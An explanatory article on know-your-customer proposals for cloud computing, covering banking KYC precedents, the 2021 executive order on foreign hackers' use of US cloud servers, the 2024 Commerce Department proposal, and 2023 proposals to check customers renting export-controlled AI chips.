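# Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing: the proposals, the 2024 Commerce Department rule and what followed

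## Cloud computing, customer checks in banking, and how US rules are made

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing would require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers, verify those identities and watch for signs of risk. US officials, researchers and companies have proposed such rules since 2021. The early proposals were aimed at foreign hackers who attack American targets from rented American servers. From 2023 on, backers also wanted the government to see who trains powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The idea comes from banking, where US institutions have had similar duties for decades. The Commerce Department published a detailed proposal for cloud providers in January 2024, and in 2025 and 2026 it used export controls for part of the same purpose.

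### Renting computers by the hour

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the most basic product that cloud companies sell. The customer rents processing, storage or networking, while the provider owns and maintains the building and machines and pays for power and cooling. The customer opens an account over the internet, picks the number and type of machines, installs whatever software it likes and pays for the time it uses. Other cloud products give the customer less control. A customer of software as a service uses a finished program such as webmail, and a customer of platform as a service writes an application but leaves the operating system and servers to the provider. An IaaS customer gets something close to a bare computer, which is useful to both laboratories and hackers.

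A cloud account is easy to open. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked the industry what providers collect before they open one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice that contains the proposed rule, reports from the answers that practices varied but that providers normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. An attacker can therefore rent a server, use it to steal data, abandon it and quickly rent another, and investigators lose the trail each time.

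Some customers buy cloud computing through a reseller, which holds an account with a cloud provider and sells the capacity under its own contracts, often with local billing or technical help. The provider may not know who the reseller's customers are. The Commerce Department's proposed rule counted US resellers as providers, but foreign resellers of US cloud capacity are harder to reach. If a foreign reseller keeps no record of its customers, a subpoena to the US provider will produce little more than the reseller's name.

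Three US companies earn most of the revenue in this market. Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks it, put worldwide revenue at $167.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon Web Services at 26 percent, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The total includes platform services and hosted private clouds as well as IaaS, and AI services made up about a third of it. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba Cloud at 4 percent each, SpaceX with its AI business xAI at 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 each. CoreWeave is one of the "neoclouds", younger firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Both develop AI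 models themselves, so AI developers and cloud providers are no longer always separate companies.

### Compute, and why AI developers rent it

Compute is the usual word for the computing power used to train or run AI models. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data. Engineers measure compute by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of these operations that hardware performs per second.

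Providers bill for AI chips by the hour, so a provider that knows how fast its chips run can estimate how much compute a customer has used without looking at the customer's data. Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) relied on this when they adapted the banking model to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They also explained why so many developers are cloud customers.

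Large models need more compute than most developers can supply themselves. A training run for a leading model uses thousands of specialized chips, joined by fast networks, for weeks or months. Egan and Heim wrote that training compute had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, faster than computing power per dollar had improved, and cited an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $50 million. A developer that buys its own chips also has to pay for the data center around them and for idle time between runs. Most developers therefore rent compute or share data centers with a cloud partner. The largest technology companies train in their own data centers, and customer checks at cloud providers would not cover that training.

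### Customer checks in US banks

Know-your-customer rules in American banking are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has amended several times, notably through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes the detailed rules, enforces them and collects the reports that banks file.

When a company applies for a bank account, the bank takes its name, address and an identifying number and checks them against documents or databases. The written procedures for this are the bank's customer identification program (CIP), a name that the Commerce Department later borrowed for its cloud rule. According to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, the bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company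 and an individual who controls it. The bank must understand what the account is for, so that it can judge the risk, and then keep watching for transactions that do not fit.

A bank must verify that the person named as a company's owner exists and is who they claim to be, but it need not establish that this person owns the company. FinCEN itself draws that distinction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). A bank may take the customer's word about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it, so a front man with a genuine passport can pass. Since February 2026, banks have not had to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account, and in November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write that relief into the regulation.

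Banks pass what they learn to the government through reports. A bank must file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction of at least $5,000 (or $2,000 for some institutions) looks wrong to its staff or software. It must also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious.

### How the duties worked in practice

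According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. That is a small sum for a large bank, so banks seem more likely to have reacted to the news that regulators had started punishing violations than to the size of the penalty.

Customers also adapted by structuring, which means splitting activity into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold. Someone with $30,000 in cash might make four deposits of $7,500 on different days to avoid a report. A bank can catch the simplest version by adding up one customer's deposits, but it can't see what that customer deposits at other banks. Any published threshold gives people a reason to do this. If the government set a reporting threshold for compute, a customer could try to divide a large training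 run among several accounts or providers.

The $10,000 threshold has not changed in more than fifty years, so inflation has pushed more and more ordinary transactions above it. Banks filed about 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in 2025, according to lawmakers' figures reported by the law firm Orrick (2026). The same lawmakers cited a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of currency reports. These lawmakers want the thresholds changed, and in a June 2026 letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) they told FinCEN that they were "deeply disappointed" that it had left them alone. The low rate of use is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, since nobody can know in advance which report an investigation will need, but banks still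 had to prepare all the reports that went unused.

A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the threshold for currency reports to $30,000, as Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds* explains. FinCEN's director has acknowledged that the Treasury may act on its own, but the department had not proposed an increase by July 2026, according to Roland (2026) in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*.

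Customer checks are expensive, though their exact cost is hard to estimate. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions that financial crime compliance cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, and institutions worldwide $274.1 billion. LexisNexis sells compliance tools, so it has an incentive to report a high figure, and the estimate covers all work against financial crime, of which customer checks are only a part. But even if KYC cost only a tenth of the US figure, that would be more than ten times the 2024 budget of FinCEN, which Egan and Heim put at $229 million, with 350 staff. Banks pay nearly all of the cost of KYC and pass on what they can to their customers.

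### The register of company owners

People could still use shell companies to get around the banks' checks, and in January 2021 Congress tried to prevent this with the Corporate Transparency Act. The act required companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN, whatever they had told their banks. The requirement took effect in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*, but it did not last. Federal courts blocked it, restored it and blocked it again in December 2024. Another court revived it in February 2025, after a new administration had taken office.

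In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing US companies' duty to report their owners, and then exempted them from it. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register in the United States must still report their foreign owners but not their American ones, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). States that oppose the change estimate that the number of companies that must report fell from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026). FinCEN plans to delete the roughly 15 million reports that US companies had already filed.

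Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion, and two county prosecutors filed their own suit in November. The prosecutors argue that without the register, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to learn who is behind a company. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) points out that the lawsuits do not change anyone's duties for now. A bank or cloud provider that deals with an American shell company can ask who owns it, but the federal government no longer keeps an up-to-date list to check the answer against.

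### From executive order to final rule

A president who wants a new regulation can start with an executive order. The order binds federal agencies, not companies, and a later president can revoke it. It also needs a legal basis. The cloud orders of January 2021 and October 2023 both rest in part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign countries and persons after declaring a national emergency. This helps explain why the rules that followed concern foreign customers.

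The agency that receives the order has to work out the details. If it is unsure how to do this, it can first publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which contains questions but no rules. The Commerce Department did so on 24 September 2021 and received 21 comments. The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which contains the full text of the intended rule, the agency's reasons and an estimate of the costs. The department published its notice for cloud providers on 29 January 2024, about 28 months after the advance notice, and accepted public comments until 29 April.

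The agency must then consider the comments, and it may rewrite the text. If it decides to go ahead, it publishes a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The rule includes the date it takes effect, and companies have to comply only from that date. An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with any comments. The Treasury used one in March 2025 to exempt US companies from ownership reporting.

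Opponents can challenge a final rule in court without showing that it is bad policy. In the ownership case, the states allege, among other things, that FinCEN gave only conclusory reasons and did not properly explain why it had abandoned its earlier findings, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). They rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. An agency that wants to undo a final rule therefore has to justify doing so.

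Dropping a proposal is far easier, because a proposed rule binds nobody. In December 2020 FinCEN proposed that banks verify identities and file reports for certain cryptocurrency transactions above $10,000. It withdrew the proposal in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026). A month later FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a proposal to make banks keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more. The threshold remains $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

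## The 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of US cloud services

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. To make American servers less useful to foreign hackers, he directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order doesn't mention training AI models, and it predates the 2023 proposals on AI compute by about two years.

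### Why foreign hackers rent American servers

American law gives some protection to foreign hackers who attack from servers in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, work against targets abroad. Inside the country, surveillance is a job for the FBI and other civilian agencies, which need a warrant. General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2021 that adversaries understood these limits and could quickly set up on an American internet provider, do their work and take everything down before a judge had issued a warrant.

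Even with a warrant, investigators can get only the records the provider holds, and these may be incomplete or false. If the hacker rented through a foreign reseller, investigators may need another government's help to get the reseller's records.

Customer checks would help more with the poor records than with the speed. A provider that had verified its customers would still have the hacker's details after the server was gone, but the government would not see the attack any sooner. Nakasone mentioned two possible remedies, laws about companies "understanding who their customers are" and closer partnership between government and industry, and did not choose between them.

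### The SolarWinds attack

The order came a few weeks after the discovery that hackers had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for monitoring computer networks. The hackers got into the system where the company assembled its Orion product and put a back door into versions released between March and June 2020, which customers installed as an ordinary update. About 18,000 organizations downloaded it. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) that, as of February 2021, the government knew of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to compromise. She described the hackers as "likely of Russian origin".

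Neuberger also said the hackers had launched the attack from inside the United States, which made it harder for the government to observe. SolarWinds' chief executive told the Senate Intelligence Committee in the *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021) that the company's analysis suggested the attackers had avoided detection by using several US-based servers and imitating legitimate network traffic. At Nakasone's hearing, Senator Angus King pointed out that the hackers had operated in the country for nine months to a year, and that the private sector, not the intelligence services, had caught them.

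On the day Trump signed the order, his national security adviser, Robert O'Brien (2021), linked it to SolarWinds. He also claimed that abuse of American IaaS products had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years". He offered no evidence for this, and it is almost certainly not literally true.

The SolarWinds hack is good evidence that American servers help foreign hackers hide, but much weaker evidence that identity checks would work. Neither Neuberger nor Ramakrishna explained how the hackers had obtained the servers or what names they had used. A group that spent months on the operation could probably have arranged false papers too. A check at sign-up also can't reveal an attack that nobody has noticed. It might have helped investigators afterwards, for example by linking servers obtained with the same payment details.

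### What providers would have to check and keep

Section 1 of the order gave the Commerce Department 180 days, until 18 July 2021, to propose rules for verifying any foreign person who opens or maintains an account. The rules had to set minimum standards for the documents and procedures that providers use. They also had to cover "sub-lessees", meaning people who rent from another renter. The order did not require foreign resellers to check customers themselves, which President Biden addressed in the 2023 AI order.

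For each foreign customer, the provider would have to keep:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access.

Most of this list resembles what banks collect from their customers. The access records are different because they build up for as long as the account is open, and they could be useful even when the customer gave a false name. An investigator might find, for example, that two accounts under different names had been managed from the same internet address.

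The department also had to avoid placing an "undue burden" on providers, and it could exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer. One ground for an exemption was that the provider already followed good security practices that deter abuse. A provider that could show this might not have to check customers' identities at all.

### Special measures against countries and persons

Section 2 covers customers whom the government already suspects. Under its two "special measures", the Secretary of Commerce could order US providers to refuse accounts or attach conditions to them.

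One measure would let the secretary restrict accounts for any foreign person located in a particular foreign jurisdiction, usually a country, including customers who had done nothing wrong. The secretary would first need reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of people there resell American IaaS products that hackers use, or obtain such products directly for hacking. The secretary would also have to consider whether the country has a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how well it has cooperated with American investigators.

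The other measure applies to a particular foreign person or company with a pattern of reselling US cloud capacity that hackers use, or of obtaining it for hacking. Before imposing this measure, the secretary would have to consider the legitimate business that runs through a reseller and whether a milder step would be enough.

Before choosing either measure, the secretary would also have to consider the harm to American providers' competitiveness, legitimate business and foreign policy. Neither special measure could take effect until at least 180 days after the department issued final rules on identity checks. The 2024 proposed rule set out the procedure for applying the measures.

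The design has a precedent in banking. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury impose special measures on banks' dealings with foreign jurisdictions and institutions that it considers a serious money-laundering concern. The Commerce Department named those measures as a similar framework when it later asked for comments on the order.

### Who counts as foreign, and the order's legal basis

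Section 5 defines its terms broadly. IaaS products include free trials, virtual servers (where customers share a physical machine) and "bare-metal" servers (where one customer gets the whole machine). A US provider is any US person that offers such a product.

The order defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organized under American law (including its foreign branches) or anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is foreign. This leaves a gap, because a company registered in Delaware is a US person even if a foreign hacker owns it. The order does not mention beneficial owners, though the proposed rule later did.

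The order covers only foreign customers because it rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also requires a declared emergency. Trump relied on the one President Obama had declared on 1 April 2015, in Executive Order 13694, over the growing number and severity of cyberattacks from abroad. A president has to renew such an emergency every year, and Biden did so in March 2021, as Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2021) records. The White House's 2025 message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still listed Trump's order among the amendments to that emergency.

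### The department's questions

The Commerce Department missed the July deadline. According to Coyle (2021), who writes a blog on security regulation, the department sent a draft to the White House for regulatory review on 6 August and got approval on 13 September. The department published it on 24 September as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking with 15 numbered questions, and allowed a month for answers.

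Some of the questions show that officials already saw the main difficulties. They asked whether providers could verify foreign customers without having to verify everyone. They acknowledged that foreign hackers can often obtain fake names and government documents, and asked whether to focus on monitoring accounts over time rather than on checks at sign-up. They were also undecided about enforcement. The department could step in only after someone had traced an attack to a provider, audit providers regularly, or have them report suspicious accounts as banks do.

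### What the 21 comments said

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized the 21 comments when it published the proposed rule in 2024. According to the bureau, many commenters supported record-keeping duties across a wide range of products, and they generally favored verifying all prospective customers, not only foreign ones. The bureau gave no counts, so its summary doesn't show how strong this support was. It also left out that at least two commenters wanted the administration to rescind the order: the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

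ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) argued that if only foreigners had to prove who they are, a foreign hacker could avoid the check by claiming to be American, so providers would have to ask Americans for at least some proof too. This seems right. ITIF added that providers would have to inspect documents from all over the world, remotely and in many languages, and that the stored scans would attract hackers.

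The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, accepted in its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* that American customers might be affected but did not think this should rule out the checks. It argued that providers will do less checking than society needs, because they earn money from anonymous accounts while other people bear most of the damage if a customer turns out to be a hacker. The center recommended a small set of checks at sign-up, a duty to verify customers again later, and freedom for providers to choose the technology. It expected these measures to give investigators what they need in most cases.

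Several commenters doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. ITIF listed ways to get around the checks, including stolen payment details, chains of shell companies and verified accounts bought on the black market. BSA, a trade group for software companies, pointed out that foreign governments support many of the hackers who attack from American clouds (Friedman 2021, *Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse*). Such hackers have the money and skill to pose as someone else.

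This objection is strong against the hope that checks will keep state hackers out, but weaker against the order's other purpose, which was to help investigators. Needing a new false identity for each server gives a hacker more work and more chances to make a mistake, and less capable criminals may not manage it at all. But if verified accounts are cheap to buy, the added trouble is small. Neither side offered much evidence on how often checks would work, and ITIF suggested that the government research this before making rules.

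Many in the industry preferred a "risk-based approach", in which each provider decides how closely to check a customer based on how risky the customer or product seems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) argued that providers already catch hackers by watching for unusual behavior and closing accounts, and that more identity data would add little. The argument has some force because behavior is harder to fake than a passport. However, closing an account does not tell investigators who was behind it, and the hacker can open another one. The Commerce Department had itself raised a possible compromise, in which all providers would meet a few fixed requirements and design the rest themselves.

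Commenters also disagreed about which companies the rule should cover. Many wanted a broad definition of a provider, to catch as much hacking as possible, while others wanted assurance that it would exclude companies that sell only finished software or development platforms. Those who addressed the question thought the order did not apply to foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Many commenters hoped that good security practices would exempt them from the cost of compliance, while some wanted no exemptions at all.

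The United States and the European Union were negotiating a new agreement on transfers of personal data, after a European court had struck down the previous one. ITIF and the Chamber also feared that new powers over foreign customers' accounts, and new records about those customers, would complicate the talks and push European customers toward non-American providers. ITIF considered the special measures unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already restrict exports of cloud services to particular countries and companies.

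### More than two years without a proposal

Comments closed on 25 October 2021, but the department did not publish its proposed rule until 29 January 2024. By then, the rulemaking had moved to a different part of the department. An official in its Intelligence and Security office had signed the advance notice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the proposal. The bureau discussed the comments in the proposal but did not explain the delay. The talks with the European Union may have been a reason to wait, though this is a guess.

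The government still did some work on the subject. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, wrote a report on foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) later urged the Commerce Department to consider that report.

The proposed rule appeared 13 weeks after Biden signed the 2023 AI order, which directed the Commerce Department to add foreign resellers and the training of large AI models to its rules. The timing suggests concern about AI revived a stalled cybersecurity rule. The department had probably done some of the drafting earlier, though, since 13 weeks is very little time to write a rule of that size.

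## Proposals in early 2023 for customer checks on AI cloud services

While the rule on foreign hackers was stalled, the Commerce Department's controls on AI chips gave people another reason to want checks on cloud customers. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports to China of chips above certain performance thresholds, including Nvidia's A100, which AI developers used to train large models. But Chinese companies could still rent these chips through cloud services. In May and June 2023, several researchers and Microsoft proposed customer checks that would have covered such rentals, and in July four members of Congress proposed banning them.

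### Renting a chip that one may not buy

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology, but not services. The Bureau of Industry and Security regards cloud computing as a service. It also treats the customer, rather than the provider, as the exporter, according to *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If a company in Shanghai trains a model on chips in Virginia, no chip leaves the United States. CSET's *U.S. Looks to Restrict China’s Access to Cloud Computing* reports that Emily Weinstein of CSET told the Wall Street Journal that any Chinese company could get access to A100s from any cloud provider and that this was "totally legal". A Chinese cloud company could even buy the chips for its own data center in the United States.

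The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Chinese companies were using cloud services to get around US chip export controls. Two employees of iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, said it was renting A100s. A Shanghai cloud company called AI-Galaxy charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, according to Slashdot's excerpt of the report, *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get U.S. Chips* reports that an unnamed American company was offering A100s to Chinese firms over the cloud, and that an executive at a Shenzhen provider said many customers had approached it through shell companies.

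These reports are good evidence that Chinese organizations rented controlled chips, but show little about how much those organizations rented from American providers. CSET pointed out that the iFlytek report did not establish that iFlytek's provider was outside China. Chinese data centers still had chips bought before October 2022, and smugglers brought in more. Customer checks at American cloud companies would not affect access to those chips.

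### Why a ban would need customer checks

Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and Weinstein of CSET, with Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a two-part analysis in May and June 2023. They asked how BIS could restrict cloud services under existing export regulations and found only one legal route. BIS can bar "US persons", defined much as in the 2021 cyber order, from supporting certain activities, even when no controlled goods are involved.

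The authors first considered using this power to keep every user in China from using the controlled chips. They examined hypothetical data centers, asking in each case whether a US person took part in the sale. The rule would cover an American company's own sales and the American employees of its separately established foreign subsidiaries, but not the subsidiaries themselves. A French provider with a data center in Indonesia could serve Chinese customers freely as long as no Americans took part in the deal.

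Foreign providers could escape the rule by taking Americans off their China sales teams, which American companies could not do. No other country had similar controls on its own citizens, so the rule would mainly burden American companies.

Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because a provider would break it only if it knew whom or what it was supporting. Companies that export goods have to do some due diligence on their buyers, but cloud companies had no such duty because they sell a service, so they did not have to find out where a customer was or which chips it was using. BIS would have to discover a forbidden sale afterwards and show that the provider had known about it. The authors concluded that controls on cloud services would probably not work until the government required more diligence, perhaps through know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

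They recommended against a ban on all users in China, at least under the regulations of the time. They thought a narrower control might be more feasible, barring American providers from offering any cloud service, on any chip, in support of China's military, security or intelligence services. Congress had given BIS clear authority for this in December 2022, but BIS had not used it by June 2023. The existing regulations covered only support for military intelligence and for weapons of mass destruction.

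The narrower control, a ban on military users, would depend even more on customer checks than a ban on all users in China. To enforce the broad ban, a provider mainly has to know where its customers are. The narrower one also requires it to know what they do and for whom, which a verified name and address would not show. CSET acknowledged that it is nearly impossible to be confident that a Chinese company is purely commercial, partly because of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to modernize its armed forces.

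### Stricter checks for customers who use more chips

Fist then wrote an article on how the checks might work with Lennart Heim of GovAI and Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk. *Foreign Policy* published it on 21 June 2023 as *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, and ChinaTalk republished it in July. Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) proposed in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* that cloud providers check any customer who uses large quantities of export-controlled chips. The checks would become more thorough as the estimated risk and the amount of computing increased, with the strictest checks for customers who wanted thousands of chips at once.

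The proposed checks were expected to affect only the small minority of customers who do supercomputing or large-scale AI training. This would avoid much of the burden critics of the 2021 cyber order had complained about, since someone renting a small server for a website would notice nothing. Providers probably already know something about their largest customers, as CNAS (2026) later acknowledged, but CNAS considered this informal knowledge a poor substitute for a duty to verify customers and report to the government.

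The proposal did not address customers who split their computing across several accounts or providers to avoid detection. It was also vague about reporting. It cited banks' suspicious-activity reports as a model but described them as covering all transactions above $10,000, which is closer to the rule for currency reports. Cloud reports modeled on currency reports would need a fixed compute threshold, while those modeled on suspicious-activity reports would rely on the provider's judgment.

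The article also proposed a way to catch chip smugglers. Sellers would register each controlled chip with BIS, and inspectors would visit a random sample of owners to check that they still had their chips. It estimated that 5,000 inspections a year, costing less than $5 million, would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. The arithmetic is plausible, because if one in every 2,000 registered chips were missing (2,500 out of five million, for example), 5,000 random checks would find at least one missing chip about 92 percent of the time.

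The authors rejected a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds. They thought the ban on exporting chips made sense because it's hard to control who uses a chip after it ships. A cloud provider, however, keeps the chip and can treat each customer differently.

### Microsoft's plan to license AI data centers

Microsoft's proposal was much wider. Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, a policy paper that Microsoft published on 25 May, called for a new agency that would license both the developers of "highly capable" AI models and the data centers where those models run. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that society should not rely on companies' good judgment and self-restraint alone. He described the duties as "KY3C", an extension of the banks' KYC rules to the cloud, the customer and the content:

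- The developer of a powerful model would have to know its cloud, which in practice meant using a licensed data center.
- For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. This could be the cloud provider, the developer or the company that runs the application.
- The public would have to know when AI had produced a video, a recording or an image, for example through a label.

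To get a license, a data center operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and possibly for compliance with export controls. Smith also suggested that operators report large uses of compute that look like training runs, so that a regulator could investigate whether the developer had the necessary license. At first, the regulator could decide whether a model needed a license based on the amount of compute used to train it. Smith considered this measure imperfect, expected better algorithms to make it less reliable, and wanted to replace it with a test of what a model can do.

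The customers in Microsoft's plan were mostly people who use a finished model. When Smith testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September 2023, he gave theft and fraud as examples of what the customer checks should prevent. He said the checks might be appropriate "at least in scenarios involving high-risk or other sensitive use cases". The plan dealt with training separately, through the developer's license, advance notice of large training runs and the suggested reports from data centers. It would have covered both American and foreign developers.

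In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, the written version of this testimony, Smith (2023) endorsed a licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He proposed combining the duties on data centers with "a new generation of export controls", so Microsoft was offering customer checks in addition to restrictions on China.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in requiring customer checks. Much of the cost of compliance, such as lawyers, identity systems and audits, does not grow in proportion to sales, so it is a smaller burden for a company of Microsoft's size than for a young firm that rents out a few thousand chips. Smith also told the Senate that leading cloud providers already looked for malicious customers and assessed new accounts for fraud, so Microsoft would already have done much of the work.

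The company also had Chinese business to protect. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both companies were offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A ban would end that business, but customer checks could let most of it continue.

Smith addressed part of the worry about competition. He wrote that license holders would not have to be giant cloud companies, and that developers could choose among several vendors or build their own licensed data centers. The plan may have been good, but Microsoft's willingness to accept these duties is weak evidence that smaller providers could afford them.

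### A bill to ban the service

Representative Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed a simpler bill on 17 July 2023. U.S. Congress' *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), or CLOUD AI Act, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to prohibit US persons and US subsidiaries from supporting remote or cloud use of the controlled chips by any entity located in China or Macau. The ban would have covered even companies with no known connection to the Chinese military. The cosponsors were Republicans Mike Lawler and Rich McCormick and Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Office of Rep. Rich McCormick (2023) presented the bill as a way to stop China from using American AI technology to strengthen its military.

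The bill covered subsidiaries, which closed one of the gaps that researchers at CSET and CNAS had found. But it did not require providers to check their customers, and it took its definition of "support" from the same export regulations, under which a provider is liable only for what it knows. A provider that never asked where its customers were might therefore have faced little risk of liability. The bill also applied only to entities located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company could perhaps have rented computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Commerce Department would have needed customer checks to enforce the ban well.

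The Biden administration was reportedly considering a less drastic measure, under which cloud companies would need the government's permission to serve Chinese customers (Chan, *Biden administration reportedly plans to curb Chinese companies’ access to Amazon*, 2023). Jackson's bill never became law, and its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct (*Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act*). The same four members later introduced the Remote Access Security Act (WTTL, *China Cloud Access Targeted*). The House passed a bill of that name by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026).

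### Ban or monitored access

The main argument against a ban was that Chinese customers turned away by American providers such as Amazon would rent similar Nvidia chips from providers in other countries. American providers would lose the sales, and the American government would lose a chance to see what those customers were doing. Schneider and colleagues also worried that a ban would leave a gap in the market for Chinese cloud companies to fill. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, argued that cloud access allows more precise controls than chip exports do.

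The argument about substitution is weaker than it looks, because foreign providers need chips that the United States controls. Schneider and colleagues wrote that Washington had no viable way to regulate foreign cloud services, yet in the same article they suggested restricting chip exports to Chinese cloud companies that refuse to screen customers at their data centers abroad. Washington could in principle regulate a French or Singaporean provider by attaching similar conditions to its chips, though this would annoy allies and do little about chips already delivered.

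The argument for a ban is that monitoring a training run does not stop it. A Chinese company that passed the checks could train a model on American chips, download it and give it to the army. Smith himself noted in Microsoft's paper that it is "trivial" to move a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, across borders. Monitored access therefore works only if someone recognizes a dangerous customer before the run is finished. That is hard to do if, as CSET wrote, nobody can confidently tell which Chinese companies are purely commercial.

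The benefit of a ban depends on how much better chips are outside China than inside it. CSET made this point when BIS asked for comments on its revised chip controls of October 2023. The revision had restricted sales to companies headquartered in China even when their data centers were abroad, and CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* described this route as the most worrying. CSET thought few Chinese organizations were likely to seek controlled chips from American providers while the gap in computing performance remained small. It advised against restricting those providers because the benefits would be limited and a ban could push China to become self-sufficient faster.

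This was a reasonable judgment in 2023, but it weakens as the gap grows. As chips abroad improve, Chinese developers have more reason to rent them and would lose more under a ban. In May 2026, Tan argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that if Washington kept restricting China's access to frontier AI, it would eventually have to restrict cloud access in some way.

### What later reporting found

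Better evidence about American providers came in August 2024, when Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases. At least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, and four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. All four went through Chinese intermediaries. If AWS had checked only its direct customers, it would have verified the intermediaries and might never have learned who was using the chips.

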